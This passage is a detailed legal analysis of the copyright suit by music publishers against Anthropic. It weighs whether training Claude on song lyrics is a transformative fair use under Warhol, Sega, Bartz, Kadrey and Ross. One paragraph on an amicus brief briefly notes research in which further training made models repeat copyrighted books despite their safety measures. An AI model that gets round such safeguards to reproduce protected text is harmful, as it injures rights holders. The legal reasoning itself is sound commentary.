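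The next important ruling may come from New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is considering fair use motions in the combined copyright cases against OpenAI. In *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, Rijo (2026) reported on November 2 that publishers asserting 10.8 million works were still waiting for his decision. The amicus briefs there show little agreement on the existing precedents. The Copyright Alliance (2026) argues that *Warhol* significantly undermines the fair use decisions AI developers cite, and that developers are wrong to rely on *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, Sag (2026) also cites *Warhol* but concludes that training is profoundly transformative, and says courts should judge this by what models produce under realistic conditions. Stein's decision would not bind Lee, but it would be another ruling on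 whether fair use covers training a generative model.

### What the appeals courts have settled

Under settled Supreme Court precedent, Lee must identify the specific use, compare its purpose with that of the lyrics, and weigh any difference against the fact that Anthropic is a business. She can't treat the copying as unfair merely because it was commercial, or as fair merely because it produced something new. *Sega* also binds her, so she can't reject Anthropic's defense simply because the copying was an intermediate step.

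The Third Circuit has settled less, and only for its own region. A company there that copies a competitor's editorial work to train a search tool with the same function can't defend itself by saying that users never saw the copies. Lee may adopt or reject this reasoning.

No appeals court has yet decided whether training a generative model is transformative, or whether the model's infringing output makes the training less fair. Appeals courts also haven't decided whether market harm includes competition from new AI-written works, or lost license fees when the training is transformative. On all four questions, the closest authority Judge Lee has is rulings by other trial judges, and the two from her own district disagreed about market harm.

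## Anthropic's case that training on lyrics is transformative

Anthropic most needs to win on whether training a generative model is transformative, one of the questions the appeals courts have left open. Its argument that training is transformative has changed little since the publishers sued in October 2023. Later that month, it told the US Copyright Office that its copying was merely an intermediate step, which extracted elements that copyright doesn't protect to create new outputs. A few months later, Anthropic (2024) applied the argument to lyrics in its brief opposing a preliminary injunction. TheNigeriaLawyer quotes Anthropic as saying that training on lyrics adds "a further purpose or different character", which is how the Supreme Court described a transformative use in *Campbell*. Anthropic develops the same idea in the April 2026 motion and September 2026 reply now before Judge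 Lee.

### From web text to a general tool

Anthropic first asks Lee to judge training separately from what Claude later writes. If she agrees, she has to identify the purpose of making copies that no user will see.

Anthropic says it trains on lyrics to teach a model how language works. According to PYMNTS, Anthropic wrote in its April motion that the lyrics "help Claude understand human language". In its *Bartz* brief, Anthropic (2025) explained that a model in training builds a kind of map of language in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. On this map, "dog" is close to "puppy" and far from "smartphone". The model derives these relationships from examples instead of having them programmed in, and lyrics supply some of those examples, as do recipes and court opinions. Songwriters, by contrast, write lyrics for people to sing, hear or read.

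Anthropic also argued in *Bartz* that it doesn't want Claude to memorize its training data, because a model that stores particular passages is worse at generalizing, which is the aim of training. This makes sense as engineering, though Anthropic's evidence for it was a declaration by Jared Kaplan, one of its co-founders. The argument may matter less in law, because Lee could follow Judge Alsup in looking at what a copier did rather than what it intended. She could then treat any lyrics that Claude memorized as part of what Anthropic did, even if Anthropic didn't want Claude to memorize them.

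PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026) summarizes the September reply, in which Anthropic says it had to collect essentially all the text publicly available on the internet for its training data, or hundreds of billions of words. Anthropic says it did not specifically seek out lyrics and that they were a tiny fraction of the total. It adds that reproducing lyrics can't have been the purpose of training, because people can already read them online for free and Claude has guardrails against supplying them.

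This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic didn't set out to build a lyrics service. A company that wanted one could have had it for far less than Claude cost. The torrenting alleged in the second suit would be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, but the publishers haven't proved it and it isn't part of this case.

Anthropic's argument that lyrics are a tiny fraction of its training data is weaker, because almost any single kind of writing is a tiny fraction of the public web, and Anthropic could give every copyright owner the same answer. Fair use law also compares the amount copied with the whole song, not with the copier's whole collection.

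Finally, Anthropic points to how people use Claude. Anthropic told Alsup that biologists had used Claude to study protein sequences, scientists to analyze whale recordings, government agencies to summarize and translate archives, and drug companies to speed up clinical trials. Consumers mostly used it to write code and do other business tasks, such as drafting emails and analyzing data. Few of these users want a song, so if Lee defines the purpose of training by the whole range of Claude's uses, writing lyrics will look incidental.

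### Why a model needs so much text

The law professors Edward Lee and Rebecca Tushnet (2026), in *Brief of Amici Curiae Copyright Law Professors*, instead describe Anthropic's purpose as training by scaling, which means improving a model by increasing its size, its training data and the computing power behind it. They recount that after decades of failure and two "AI winters", when funding dried up, researchers began to find around 2009 that systems which learn from data got better as they grew.

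Kaplan, who vouched for Anthropic's account of training in *Bartz*, showed in 2020 with other researchers at OpenAI that language models improved predictably with more data, computing power and parameters. In 2022 a team at DeepMind tested 400 models on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens of text. It concluded that developers had been giving their models too little text, and that data should grow in about the same proportion as the model.

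The professors add that scaling would be impossible if developers had to license all this text, citing a 2021 article by Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey. Lemley was later one of Anthropic's lawyers in *Bartz*, so the article isn't a wholly disinterested source, though it predates the case.

The history explains why a developer would gather billions of words without sorting through them song by song, but not why any particular lyric had to be among them, which is mostly a question for the third factor. Building better AI is also a very broad purpose for a test of the specific use, since nearly all copying by an AI company would serve it. Alsup described the purpose more narrowly in *Bartz*, writing that Anthropic copied books to map the statistical relationships between fragments of text, so that the finished model could take in new text and respond as a person might. Judge Lee could adopt that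 description without deciding how far progress in AI excuses copying.

### The comparison with a human reader

Anthropic begins its April motion by comparing Claude's training to how "a human learns from reading and re-reading books, poems, stories, lyrics" and absorbs their themes, substance and style, according to Complete Music Update's *Universal Music has shot itself in the foot over AI fair use* (2026). A songwriter who grew up listening to the Beach Boys, for example, doesn't need their publisher's permission to write about surfing. Anthropic says training similarly gives Claude abilities far beyond the texts it learned from, so that it can reason, explain, code and create.

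The comparison fits copyright law well on one point, since anyone may use general themes and styles, and a publisher can't stop other people from learning them.

The comparison with a human reader fits the copying itself less well. Copyright gives owners no right to control reading, and a person who reads a lyric makes no copy that the law recognizes. Anthropic had to make several copies before Claude could learn anything, so it needs a defense that a reader doesn't. The comparison also doesn't protect regurgitation, because someone who is free to memorize a song may still infringe by writing out the words and publishing them.

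In *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria objected to the comparison. He wrote that, as far as the market is concerned, teaching children to write is nothing like building a product that lets one person generate countless competing works. But he still found training highly transformative. Lee could therefore reject the comparison, which illustrates Anthropic's argument more than it supports it, and still accept that argument on the first factor.

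### Copying as an intermediate step

Courts have several times found fair use when companies copied entire works to make something else. Anthropic cited two of these cases, *Sega v. Accolade* and *Authors Guild v. Google*, throughout its *Bartz* brief. The law professors have now cited both to Judge Lee.

Accolade's engineers studied Sega's code, then wrote a manual that contained none of it. The company used the manual to write its own games. Edward Lee and Tushnet emphasize the Ninth Circuit's reasoning that copyright exists to promote this kind of growth in creative work, which builds on the unprotected ideas in earlier works.

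*Sony v. Connectix* (2000) also helps Anthropic. Connectix repeatedly copied the software built into Sony's PlayStation while developing a program that let people play PlayStation games on an ordinary computer. The Ninth Circuit did not require Connectix to use the method that involved the fewest copies. It also accepted that the new program might cost Sony some money.

*Connectix* binds Lee just as *Sega* does. In both cases, as in training, the copying was commercial and customers never saw the copies. Accolade and Connectix competed with the companies whose code they copied, but Anthropic doesn't publish songs, so it may be in a better position on that point.

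Anthropic's comparison to Accolade and Connectix is difficult because those companies copied software to get unprotected functional information, such as how a console recognizes a game, and a lyric contains very little of that. Anthropic can reply that facts about language, such as which words tend to follow others, are also unprotected, even when the evidence for them comes from a song.

Weld (2026) reported in *Tech Groups Urge Court To Find AI Training Is Fair Use* that five technology industry groups backed Anthropic. Three of them, including NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, submitted a joint brief. In it, they called training a "paradigmatic application" of an established fair use principle and described the developers' copying as intermediate, according to MediaPost's *Tech Industry Backs Anthropic In Copyright Battle With Music Publishers*.

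The other two groups, Chamber of Progress and Engine Advocacy, make a stronger claim. According to Constantine Cannon (2026), the law firm that filed their brief, AI systems draw on the unprotected factual elements of works, not the specific expression that copyright protects.

That argument is hard to maintain for every lyric. Accolade's manual contained no code, but a model that can recite a song has kept more than facts about it. Anthropic also won on training in *Bartz* without this argument, and Alsup accepted there that the company wanted the books for their good writing. Anthropic would have a stronger case if it conceded that Claude learns from expression and argued that the learning serves a different purpose.

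A second group of cases, about search engines and similar tools, fits that version of the argument better. In *Kelly v. Arriba Soft* (2003) and *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007), the Ninth Circuit allowed search engines to copy photographs and show thumbnails in their results. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, allowed Google to scan millions of books so people could search inside them. The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), from a digital rights nonprofit, adds *A.V. v. iParadigms* (2009), in which another appeals court allowed a plagiarism detection service to store students' papers.

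These companies copied photographs, novels and essays, which can be as expressive as lyrics. The courts still found fair use because the companies used the copies to help people find things or to catch cheating, rather than offering them for people to enjoy as photographs or novels.

But a search engine directs people to the original or tells them something about it, while Claude usually writes its own text instead, including song lyrics when a user asks for them. None of the companies in these cases had built a tool that produces new works of the kind they had copied.

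The Google decision also depended on the public seeing only short snippets of each book. Google turned snippets off for dictionaries, cookbooks and books of short poems, where a single snippet might be all that a reader wanted. A lyric resembles a short poem. Anthropic can answer that its guardrails serve the same purpose as Google's limits, and it cites an expert who found the current ones "extremely effective". If Lee accepts the parallel, how much the Google case helps Anthropic will depend on how well its current and earlier guardrails have worked.

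The professors' other main precedent is *Google v. Oracle*. Google had copied about 11,500 lines of code from the programming language Java so that programmers could write apps for Android phones using commands they already knew. The Supreme Court found this transformative because Google had created a new platform for other people to build on. Edward Lee and Tushnet see Claude as the same kind of platform. The comparison is reasonable, and the decision binds Judge Lee. But the Court thought the copied code was further from the core of copyright than most computer programs, and song lyrics are very close to that core.

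### *Warhol* and commercial use

Anthropic cites *Warhol* to support its claim that training is a separate use, and it also relies on the idea that fair use is about substitution. In a passage from the April motion quoted by Complete Music Update, it says the question is whether it used a work for a purpose "the same as, or highly similar" to the original's. Anthropic considers it irrelevant whether a transformative use helped a new competitor enter the market.

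This argument is strong if Lee considers only the training. Nobody could use a tokenized training copy of a Beyoncé song in place of the song, whereas Condé Nast could put *Orange Prince* on a magazine cover in place of Goldsmith's photograph. The argument is weaker if Lee also considers the finished product, as the Third Circuit did in *Ross*. She would then have to decide whether a general-purpose model shares a purpose with lyrics because it can write them, among many other things.

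EFF disputes the publishers' claim that *Warhol* was a "sea change". It points out that the Supreme Court reaffirmed *Campbell* and *Google v. Oracle*, and says that judges therefore don't need to re-examine the older technology cases. EFF is right that those cases are still good law. But its definition of a transformative use as one that "adds something new and important" is too loose after *Warhol*, which made clear that adding something new isn't always enough.

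Commerciality is harder for Anthropic to address, because it sells access to Claude. In its *Bartz* brief, Anthropic said that it had moved from pure research toward commercial products between late 2022 and early 2023. It said it sells its models partly because a safe model that nobody uses can't fully demonstrate what safe AI can do. A judge is unlikely to give this reason much weight, since many businesses have good motives besides profit.

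Anthropic has a better answer in the precedents, where Accolade, Connectix and Google all won despite being businesses. Under the sliding scale in *Campbell* and *Warhol*, Anthropic's revenue should hardly matter if Lee finds that training has a very different purpose from a lyric.

### What *Bartz* and *Kadrey* add

Anthropic's most direct support comes from its own earlier case, *Bartz*. Five music copyright suits were pending against the company by September 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune quotes Anthropic as saying that training is a transformative fair use "as the court held in Bartz". Edward Lee and Tushnet argue that the training in *Bartz* is the same training at issue here, so Judge Lee should reach the same conclusion. They seem right that the process is the same. Judge Alsup wrote in *Bartz* that Anthropic's models trained on books "to turn a hard corner and create something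 different", which describes training on lyrics equally well.

Anthropic quotes a line from Alsup that helps its case less than it appears to. Complete Music Update reports that he called training "among the most transformative [uses] many of us will see in our lifetimes", with "uses" in brackets. The professors quote more of the sentence, and its subject is "the technology at issue". A technology can change society without making every act of copying behind it transformative in the copyright sense. Anthropic doesn't need this line, because Alsup said elsewhere that the use of the books was transformative.

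In *Bartz*, Anthropic told Judge Alsup that the authors did not contend Claude would generate copies of their books. It argued that training did not take any of their market because training never showed their works to users. Anthropic can't say the same about the music publishers, who have lyrics from Claude in evidence, so it now relies on its guardrails and on treating outputs as a separate use from training.

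*Kadrey* also supports Anthropic on the first factor. Chhabria's finding is more persuasive than a second enthusiastic opinion would have been, because he was far more worried than Alsup about what AI would do to authors. But Anthropic has to ask Lee to follow Chhabria on that factor and not on the fourth.

### The benefit to the public

Courts consider public benefit under the first factor because they judge a use in light of copyright's purpose. In the April motion, Anthropic calls its way of developing models the kind of new idea that the Copyright Act "not only allows, but encourages". It used the same phrase in its *Bartz* brief, citing *Perfect 10*, where the Ninth Circuit had praised fair use for letting new ideas build on earlier ones.

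The publishers reply that copyright exists to encourage human creativity and that Claude's output isn't human. In response, Edward Lee and Tushnet cite *Golan v. Holder* (2012), in which the Supreme Court said that the constitutional purpose of copyright includes spreading knowledge as well as encouraging new works. They also point out that people use AI to help them create. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that a machine can't be an author under the Copyright Act but accepted that a person can be the author of a work made with AI's help.

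EFF develops the second point, arguing that most "AI-generated" works are really AI-assisted because a person has an idea, writes prompts and keeps trying until the result is right. It compares AI to the camera, which people once dismissed as a machine that did the creating by itself. EFF's account of photography's copyright history is shaky. It says the Copyright Office wouldn't register photographs before 1909, but Congress had extended copyright to photographs in 1865, and the Supreme Court upheld the copyright in one in 1884, in a case EFF itself cites.

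EFF's examples of creative work with AI include Nettrice Gaskins's portrait of the novelist Octavia Butler, on display at San Francisco's airport, and a *Cosmopolitan* cover. Nearly all are visual art, so they provide little evidence about Claude or lyrics, but they support the general claim that people can use a generative model to make something of their own.

EFF also cites the Supreme Court's 1984 ruling for Sony, which film studios had sued over the home videotape recorder it began selling in 1975. A video rental market that few people had expected grew up after the ruling. EFF takes this as a warning to judges against expanding copyright because of predictions about a new technology. The case fits training less closely, because Sony made a machine that viewers used to copy programs, while Anthropic copied the lyrics itself.

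Anthropic has to show that Claude's benefit to the public, which is hard to doubt, is connected to the copying. A drug company can't copy a textbook without permission merely because its research saves lives. Claude's work on proteins doesn't obviously depend on pop songs, and Anthropic's claim that lyrics were a negligible part of the data suggests that the public would have lost little if they had been left out. Anthropic's best response is that the same could be said of almost any other small category of text. If every owner could withdraw their work on that ground, there might not be enough text left to train a general model.

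## The publishers' case that it is not

Anthropic describes its purpose as building a general model of language. Concord Music Group and the other music publishers say this is the wrong use to consider, because they are suing only over the song lyrics Anthropic copied. In their March motion, they argue that Anthropic trained on lyrics so that Claude could answer requests for lyrics. If so, the copies served the same purpose as the originals and the use wasn't transformative.

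### What counts as the use

The publishers rely heavily on *Warhol*'s requirement that a court start with the specific use the copyright owner challenges. They expect Anthropic to argue that training on text in general is transformative, and they answer that Judge Lee has to decide whether training on the lyrics is.

The publishers are right that a copyright suit is about particular works, but that doesn't settle why Anthropic copied them, since it trained Claude on the lyrics in the same way as on the rest of its text. In the Google Books case, the Second Circuit judged the purpose of the scans by looking at the whole search project. That case differs in a way that helps the publishers, because each scan let people search that book, which made its use to Google easy to see. It is much harder to see how a copy of one song helps a model write code.

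The publishers also cite *Warhol* for the rule that a court should ask objectively what the copier did with the original, and that the copier's stated intent isn't decisive. They use this rule against Anthropic's claim that it only meant to teach a neural network how human language works.

The rule is also a problem for the publishers. Their argument that Anthropic trained Claude on lyrics so that it could supply lyrics is also a claim about intent, and they support it with Anthropic's internal records. Lee could treat those records as evidence of what Anthropic designed the training to do, which is closer to an objective question. If she set intent aside completely, she would know only that the lyrics went into a model that can supply lyrics and do many other things.

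### Copies and remixes

The same-purpose argument is simplest for full lyrics. Publishers license their lyrics to websites and apps where fans look them up. When Claude gives a user those lyrics, the publishers say, it provides a "one-for-one substitute" for the work that Anthropic copied.

The publishers cite *Leadsinger v. BMG Music Publishing* (2008), another dispute over lyrics. Leadsinger sold a karaoke microphone that showed song lyrics on a television, and it said this helped people learn to sing. The Ninth Circuit found that the company's basic purpose was to sell its device, and rejected the fair use defense. The decision binds Judge Lee and makes it hard to defend an output that prints a whole lyric. It is weaker authority on training, because Leadsinger copied the words only to display them.

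Claude has also produced what the publishers call "mashups and mangled copies" of their lyrics. These contain some new expression, but the publishers argue that after *Warhol*, new expression alone doesn't make a use transformative. If it did, they say, anyone could make a derivative work without paying, and the owner's right to license such works would be worth very little.

The Supreme Court said that a transformative use has to change the original more than an ordinary derivative work does. It gave the example of a commercial remix of Prince's "Purple Rain", which would not win on the first fair use factor just because it had a different aesthetic. The publishers say Claude's altered lyrics are remixes of this kind.

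The Ninth Circuit had already taken a strict view of such works in *Dr. Seuss Enterprises v. ComicMix* (2020), which the publishers cite throughout their motion. ComicMix had prepared a book called *Oh, the Places You'll Boldly Go!*, which put *Star Trek* characters into close imitations of Dr. Seuss's drawings. The court called the book a mash-up and held that it was not fair use, largely because it repackaged Dr. Seuss's work without commenting on it.

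The *Dr. Seuss* decision also binds Lee, who said in October that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use. If she meant lyrics that combine pieces of existing songs, she would have to explain how they differ from ComicMix's book.

### The advertiser's jingle

The publishers make the same argument about lyrics Claude writes that don't copy existing ones. In their example, an advertiser who needs words for a commercial could pay a songwriter whose lyrics Anthropic used in training, but asks Claude for a jingle instead. The publishers say that the jingle has exactly the same purpose as the songwriter's work, and that it exists only because Anthropic copied work like the songwriter's.

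Their other example is a Spotify playlist compiled by an algorithm. If it includes a song with lyrics by Claude, that song takes a place that could have gone to one with human-written lyrics. *Warhol* supports the general concern, because the Supreme Court tied the first factor to the problem of substitution, which it called copyright's "bête noire".

The jingle example persuasively describes how AI could take work from songwriters, but it fits copyright law less well. The advertiser was going to commission a new jingle, so the songwriter loses a job, not a sale of any lyric that Anthropic copied. Another songwriter could have learned from the first one's jingles and taken the same job without infringing anything. Copyright protects the lyrics a songwriter has written, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will hire them to write more.

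The example would fit better if the advertiser had planned to license an existing song. If a carmaker had planned to pay for a Rolling Stones song in a commercial but used Claude's jingle instead, the publishers would lose a fee for a work they own. But advertisers often pay for a famous song because people already know it, and a new jingle can't offer that. How often Claude replaces a license is a question for the fourth factor.

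*Warhol* also differs from the jingle example because *Orange Prince* visibly contained Goldsmith's photograph, while a new jingle contains none of the songwriter's expression.

The publishers therefore need Lee to judge the training copies by what the finished model does. *Ross* is their best support, because the courts compared the search tool's purpose with Westlaw's even though users never saw the headnotes. A court could treat a model that writes original jingles the same way.

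Lee would still have to decide how broadly to describe the purpose. "Supplying words for songs" covers both a Beyoncé lyric and a toothpaste jingle, but by the same reasoning any novel Claude writes has the same purpose as the novels it trained on, a conclusion Judge Alsup rejected for books in *Bartz*. Lee could take a middle position and hold that verbatim copies share the lyrics' purpose, but that new lyrics don't share it closely enough to outweigh Claude's other uses.

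### Lyrics and Claude's other skills

Anthropic's argument that its purpose was transformative depends on Claude's abilities beyond producing lyrics. The publishers answer that no evidence in the record links training on their lyrics to any of those abilities, such as writing computer code, solving an equation or interpreting a radiology image. If the lyrics contributed nothing to them, the publishers argue, producing lyrics is the only use left to consider.

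According to MLex's *Music publishers say Claude AI does not 'transform' copied lyrics* (2026), the publishers said in August that "AI technology is not alchemy." They said Anthropic could not argue "with a straight face" that it had copied "American Pie" and "What a Wonderful World" so that Claude could conduct drug research or remove lead cables from Lake Tahoe.

The publishers also went further in August than in March, according to Williams in *AI Litigation Tracker*, a regular review from the law firm McKool Smith. They now argue that lyrics are useful as training data only for generating lyrics. That is probably too strong, because lyrics contain slang, rhyme, metaphor and stories told in very few words, and a model might use what it learned from them to translate a poem or understand a joke. The publishers don't need to make this claim, since Anthropic has the burden of proving its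 defense.

Anthropic replied in September that any individual piece of training data has only a marginal effect on a model. MLex's *Anthropic files reply for judgment against music publishers' US copyright claims* (2026) quotes its explanation that "what matters is having a large and diverse set of materials". Anthropic described the lyrics as a byproduct of assembling that set. It doesn't try to trace a particular skill to "American Pie", because it says each text makes a small contribution to a general ability.

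This is a reasonable description of language models. Usually nobody can identify the texts that enabled a model to write a polite email. If Lee required that kind of evidence for each work, developers could almost never provide it, and general training would fail the first factor whatever its purpose.

Anthropic's reply also weakens part of the publishers' case. If one text has almost no effect on what Claude can do, the 499 songs in the suit probably contributed little to its ability to write a new jingle. Claude could presumably have learned to write jingles from other lyrics, poems and advertisements. The publishers would have as much trouble linking their songs to that skill as Anthropic has linking them to code. They don't have this problem with verbatim copies, because Claude can hardly recite a particular song without having learned its words from somewhere.

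Researchers could narrow the dispute by training one model with lyrics and an otherwise identical one without, then comparing how well they write code, answer questions and compose songs. If the models differed only at writing songs, the publishers' argument would be much stronger. If the model without lyrics were slightly worse at many tasks, Anthropic could say that lyrics contribute to general ability. The test would measure the effect of lyrics as a category, though, and would reveal little about the effect of any one song.

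Anthropic's reply that the lyrics are a marginal byproduct also makes it hard to explain why it had to copy them at all. PayAuthors reports that the publishers treat this reply as an admission that Anthropic had no justification under *Warhol*. That argument also bears on how much Anthropic was entitled to copy.

### Commercial use

The publishers call Anthropic's use "unabashedly commercial" and say that *Warhol* made commercial use an important consideration again. If Lee finds that supplying lyrics serves the same purpose as the publishers' own use, the fact that Anthropic sells access to Claude should count heavily against it.

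The publishers argue that money matters because of how it affects authors' incentive to write. They say noncommercial copying by someone with no assets reduces that incentive only a little, but it falls much more when a rich company copies a work to make money and doesn't pay, even if the company makes something useful. They point out that investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion when the publishers filed their motion.

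The valuation is less relevant than they suggest, because the statute concerns the commercial nature of the use, which doesn't depend on the defendant's wealth. The license at issue in *Warhol* was worth only $10,000. Lee has better evidence that the use is commercial, since customers pay for Claude.

The publishers also quote *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), in which the Supreme Court ruled against a magazine that had printed passages from Gerald Ford's memoirs before they were published. The Court was concerned about copiers who profit from a work "without paying the customary price". Publishers sell licenses to websites that display lyrics, so there is a customary price for that use. Whether there is one for training is part of the dispute about licensing markets.

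Commerciality is unlikely to decide the first factor by itself, since Accolade, Connectix and Google all won even though their uses were commercial. The publishers say courts must look more closely at fair use decisions from before *Warhol* that relied on a broader idea of transformation, but Lee can't simply disregard Ninth Circuit decisions that the Supreme Court didn't overrule.

### Copyright and human authors

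Before they reach the four factors, the publishers argue that Anthropic's use is contrary to the purpose of fair use. They say Claude doesn't need the financial incentive that copyright gives authors because it "just assembles imitations of human expression" from statistical correlations. In their view, Anthropic copied human lyrics to build a machine that can produce endless alternatives in seconds, which leaves songwriters with less reason to write.

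The publishers cite section 107, which lists criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching, scholarship and research as examples of fair purposes, and argue that all of these involve human creativity. They also cite the Supreme Court's 1984 decision about Sony's videotape recorder, which EFF uses to warn against expanding copyright. Under the passage they rely on, courts must interpret the Copyright Act in light of its basic purpose when a new technology makes its wording ambiguous, and that purpose is to stimulate "artistic creativity for the general public good".

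Other cases they cite, including *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, are about who can be an author. In *Naruto v. Slater* (2016), a judge in Lee's district dismissed a copyright suit brought on behalf of a monkey that had taken photographs of itself. In *Urantia Foundation v. Maaherra* (1997), both sides believed that a book came from celestial beings, and the Ninth Circuit upheld its copyright only because people had selected and arranged the material.

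These decisions show that Claude can't own a copyright in a song, but they don't address whether Anthropic could copy songs to train it. A fair use doesn't have to produce something that copyright protects. The Ninth Circuit allowed search engines to display automatically made thumbnails, although nobody claimed that the thumbnails showed human creativity. The statute also introduces its list of purposes with "such as," so the list doesn't exclude others.

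The argument about incentives is stronger, and Judge Chhabria agreed with its premise in *Kadrey*. His June opinion (Northern District of California, 2025) said that copyright law aims "above all else" to preserve the incentive for human beings to create. He still found Meta's training highly transformative and considered the threat to authors mainly as a matter of market harm. Lee could do the same, in which case the publishers would need evidence that songwriters are likely to earn less, not just a general claim that machines discourage human art.

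### Why the publishers prefer *Ross*

The publishers have to explain why Lee shouldn't follow Alsup and Chhabria, the two judges in her district who found training transformative. Their main answer is that neither judge had evidence of infringing output. Williams also considered the infringing output a substantial difference from earlier fair use cases. That difference may be the best reason for Lee to reach another result without deciding that the two judges were wrong.

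The publishers also argue that Alsup and Chhabria made legal mistakes. They say the judges considered how the developers used text in general, but not how they used the plaintiffs' particular books or whether the developers needed those books. This is only partly fair to Alsup, who did consider why Anthropic valued the authors' books but didn't think that this gave the training the same purpose as the books.

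The publishers say that Alsup ignored commerciality in his analysis of training and that Chhabria mentioned it but gave it no weight. Alsup's omission is a gap, since *Warhol* requires a judge to weigh commerciality against any difference in purpose. The omission may not have changed his result, because he thought the purposes were so different that Anthropic's revenue would have mattered little. If Lee sees more overlap between Claude's purpose and that of the lyrics, she will have more reason to address commerciality.

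The publishers find *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* more instructive. They say Anthropic took lyrics to make it easier to develop a tool that reproduces lyrics or writes substitutes for them, just as Ross took headnotes to make it easier to develop a rival to Westlaw.

The music publishers filed both of their briefs before the Third Circuit affirmed Bibas's ruling in September, but the affirmance strengthens their comparison. Montgomery-Reeves wrote that Ross had used the headnotes for "a highly similar purpose" while hoping to compete directly with their owner. She also observed that copyright cases often involve new technology and that courts regularly apply established principles to it. The publishers ask Lee to do the same when they say that their case is not "a referendum on AI technology".

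The publishers' facts are stronger than Thomson Reuters's were because Claude has given people the lyrics themselves, but weaker because Ross's product did only one thing and Claude does many. To apply the Ross decision here, Lee would have to treat lyrics as a separate function of Claude and compare that function with the publishers' business. She could reasonably do so, since a company shouldn't be able to excuse a competing product just by bundling it with unrelated ones.

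### The industry briefs

Trade groups filed two proposed amicus briefs supporting the publishers on March 30. Eight music organizations joined the Recording Industry Association of America's *Amicus Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026). Some of the plaintiffs or their affiliates belong to two of these organizations, so the brief is not an independent view of the dispute. It mostly concerns market harm, but parts of it are relevant to the purpose of the use.

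The music groups point out that, unlike a parody, Claude doesn't comment on the songs it learned from. They also say developers copy lyrics because the expression in them is valuable for generating other expressive works. This argument contradicts the tech groups' claim that AI systems draw only on unprotected facts, though Anthropic won on training in *Bartz* without relying on that claim.

In their brief, the music groups then try to distinguish *Sega v. Accolade* by arguing that Accolade copied only computer code and not the creative sights and sounds of Sega's games. This distinction is somewhat too simple, since the Ninth Circuit noted that Accolade had disassembled entire programs. The groups' more convincing point is that Accolade wanted functional information, which lyrics mostly lack.

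Book, journal and news publishers and the Authors Guild make a broader argument in the Association of American Publishers' *Brief of Amici Curiae AAP, N/MA, STM, and Authors Guild* (2026). They say that storing copies of texts is not transformative, and that using the copies to generate similar text is "just more copying". To show that models store texts, they cite work by Ahmed and colleagues at Stanford and Yale on extracting books from commercial models, and a finding by Liu and colleagues that additional training could make models repeat copyrighted books despite their safety measures.

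This research makes it harder to claim that models retain only abstract facts about language from training. But in *Bartz*, Alsup had already assumed for the sake of argument that models store copies of the works they are trained on, and he still ruled for Anthropic on training. The Association of American Publishers and its allies need Lee to disagree with him about the legal significance of stored copies, or to find that their significance changes once a model outputs them to users.

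Their brief also discusses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up a web page and uses its text to answer a question. A reader who gets a summary of a news article this way may not visit the newspaper's site. That is a serious concern for news publishers, but it has little to do with whether Anthropic could train on lyrics, because the model copies the page when the user asks, not during training.

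Another part of the brief may help Anthropic. To show that developers ought to pay for well-edited writing, the book and news publishers argue that it is especially valuable to AI companies because models trained on it produce better output than models trained on social media posts. But if good prose improves a model's writing in general, good lyrics might too, which would weaken the music publishers' claim that there is no evidence their songs helped Claude do anything except produce lyrics.

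## Whether Claude's lyric outputs count against the training

The publishers' argument that training served the same purpose as their lyrics depends on Judge Lee considering Claude's later outputs. PayAuthors reports that Anthropic says considering those outputs would wrongly merge two uses that *Warhol* requires a court to judge separately. The publishers say the outputs show what the training was for.

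### One use or two

The text of *Warhol* favors Anthropic on whether training and output are separate uses. The decision calls for analyzing the specific use that the copyright owner says infringes, and the publishers allege that both training and Claude's output infringe. Training happened before any user typed a prompt, and a publisher could sue over either kind of copying without mentioning the other.

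The Supreme Court ruled on the foundation's license to the magazine but not on whether Warhol could make the picture, even though the license depended on the picture. Lee could likewise decide that the training was fair use and that some of the outputs weren't.

But judges can still consider what a copy was for under *Warhol*, because the test is what the user does with the original work. The Court worked out the purpose of the foundation's license from how a magazine would use the picture, since a license does nothing by itself. The same reasoning applies to a training copy. Anthropic made it to produce a finished model, and a judge can hardly describe that purpose without saying something about what the model does.

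In *Sony v. Connectix*, one of the precedents that helps Anthropic most, the Ninth Circuit also judged Connectix's copies by the program the company was developing. Sony didn't claim that the finished program contained any infringing code, so the court never had to decide what would follow if it had. In *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria similarly judged Meta's downloads by the training they were for.

Practical reasons support either approach. If Claude unlawfully reproduced a song's lyrics, the publishers could win damages for that output without Lee having to rule against training that also helps programmers and translators. But if she ignored the outputs completely, any developer could say that its training was for learning language, even if it had built the model to sell copies of songs.

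The better reading of *Warhol* is probably that training Claude and generating outputs are two separate uses, but that the outputs are evidence of the purpose of training. How much they prove depends on what Claude wrote and how often it wrote such text for real users.

### Four kinds of lyric output

Lee complained in October that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of output. Four categories matter here, and an invented song, "Paper Lanterns", can illustrate them.

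Suppose a user asks for the words to "Paper Lanterns" and Claude prints all three verses. In the Concord Music Group motion, the publishers call this kind of output infringement "pure and simple". They cite *Harper & Row*, in which a magazine lost its fair use defense after copying about 300 words from a manuscript of more than 200,000. Anthropic says the user who asked for the lyrics, not Anthropic, copied them. Verbatim lyrics are the publishers' best evidence that the training was not fair use, because Claude gives the user the same text that Anthropic copied, for the same purpose.

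Another user asks for a short poem about a summer festival and gets the chorus of "Paper Lanterns", without its title. The publishers say Claude reproduced their lyrics in response to dozens of indirect requests and prompts for derivative works. They argue that it would be unfair to hold users responsible for copying they never requested. Anthropic's claim that users cause the outputs doesn't fit this example well, but the example is weaker evidence of what Anthropic wanted, because a company that wants its model to write poems gains nothing when the model reproduces an existing song instead.

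A third user asks Claude to turn "Paper Lanterns" into a retirement speech, and Claude keeps the chorus but changes the verses. The publishers call such altered lyrics unlicensed remixes. Anthropic says Claude uses lyrics to generate new language rather than simply replicating them, according to PYMNTS.

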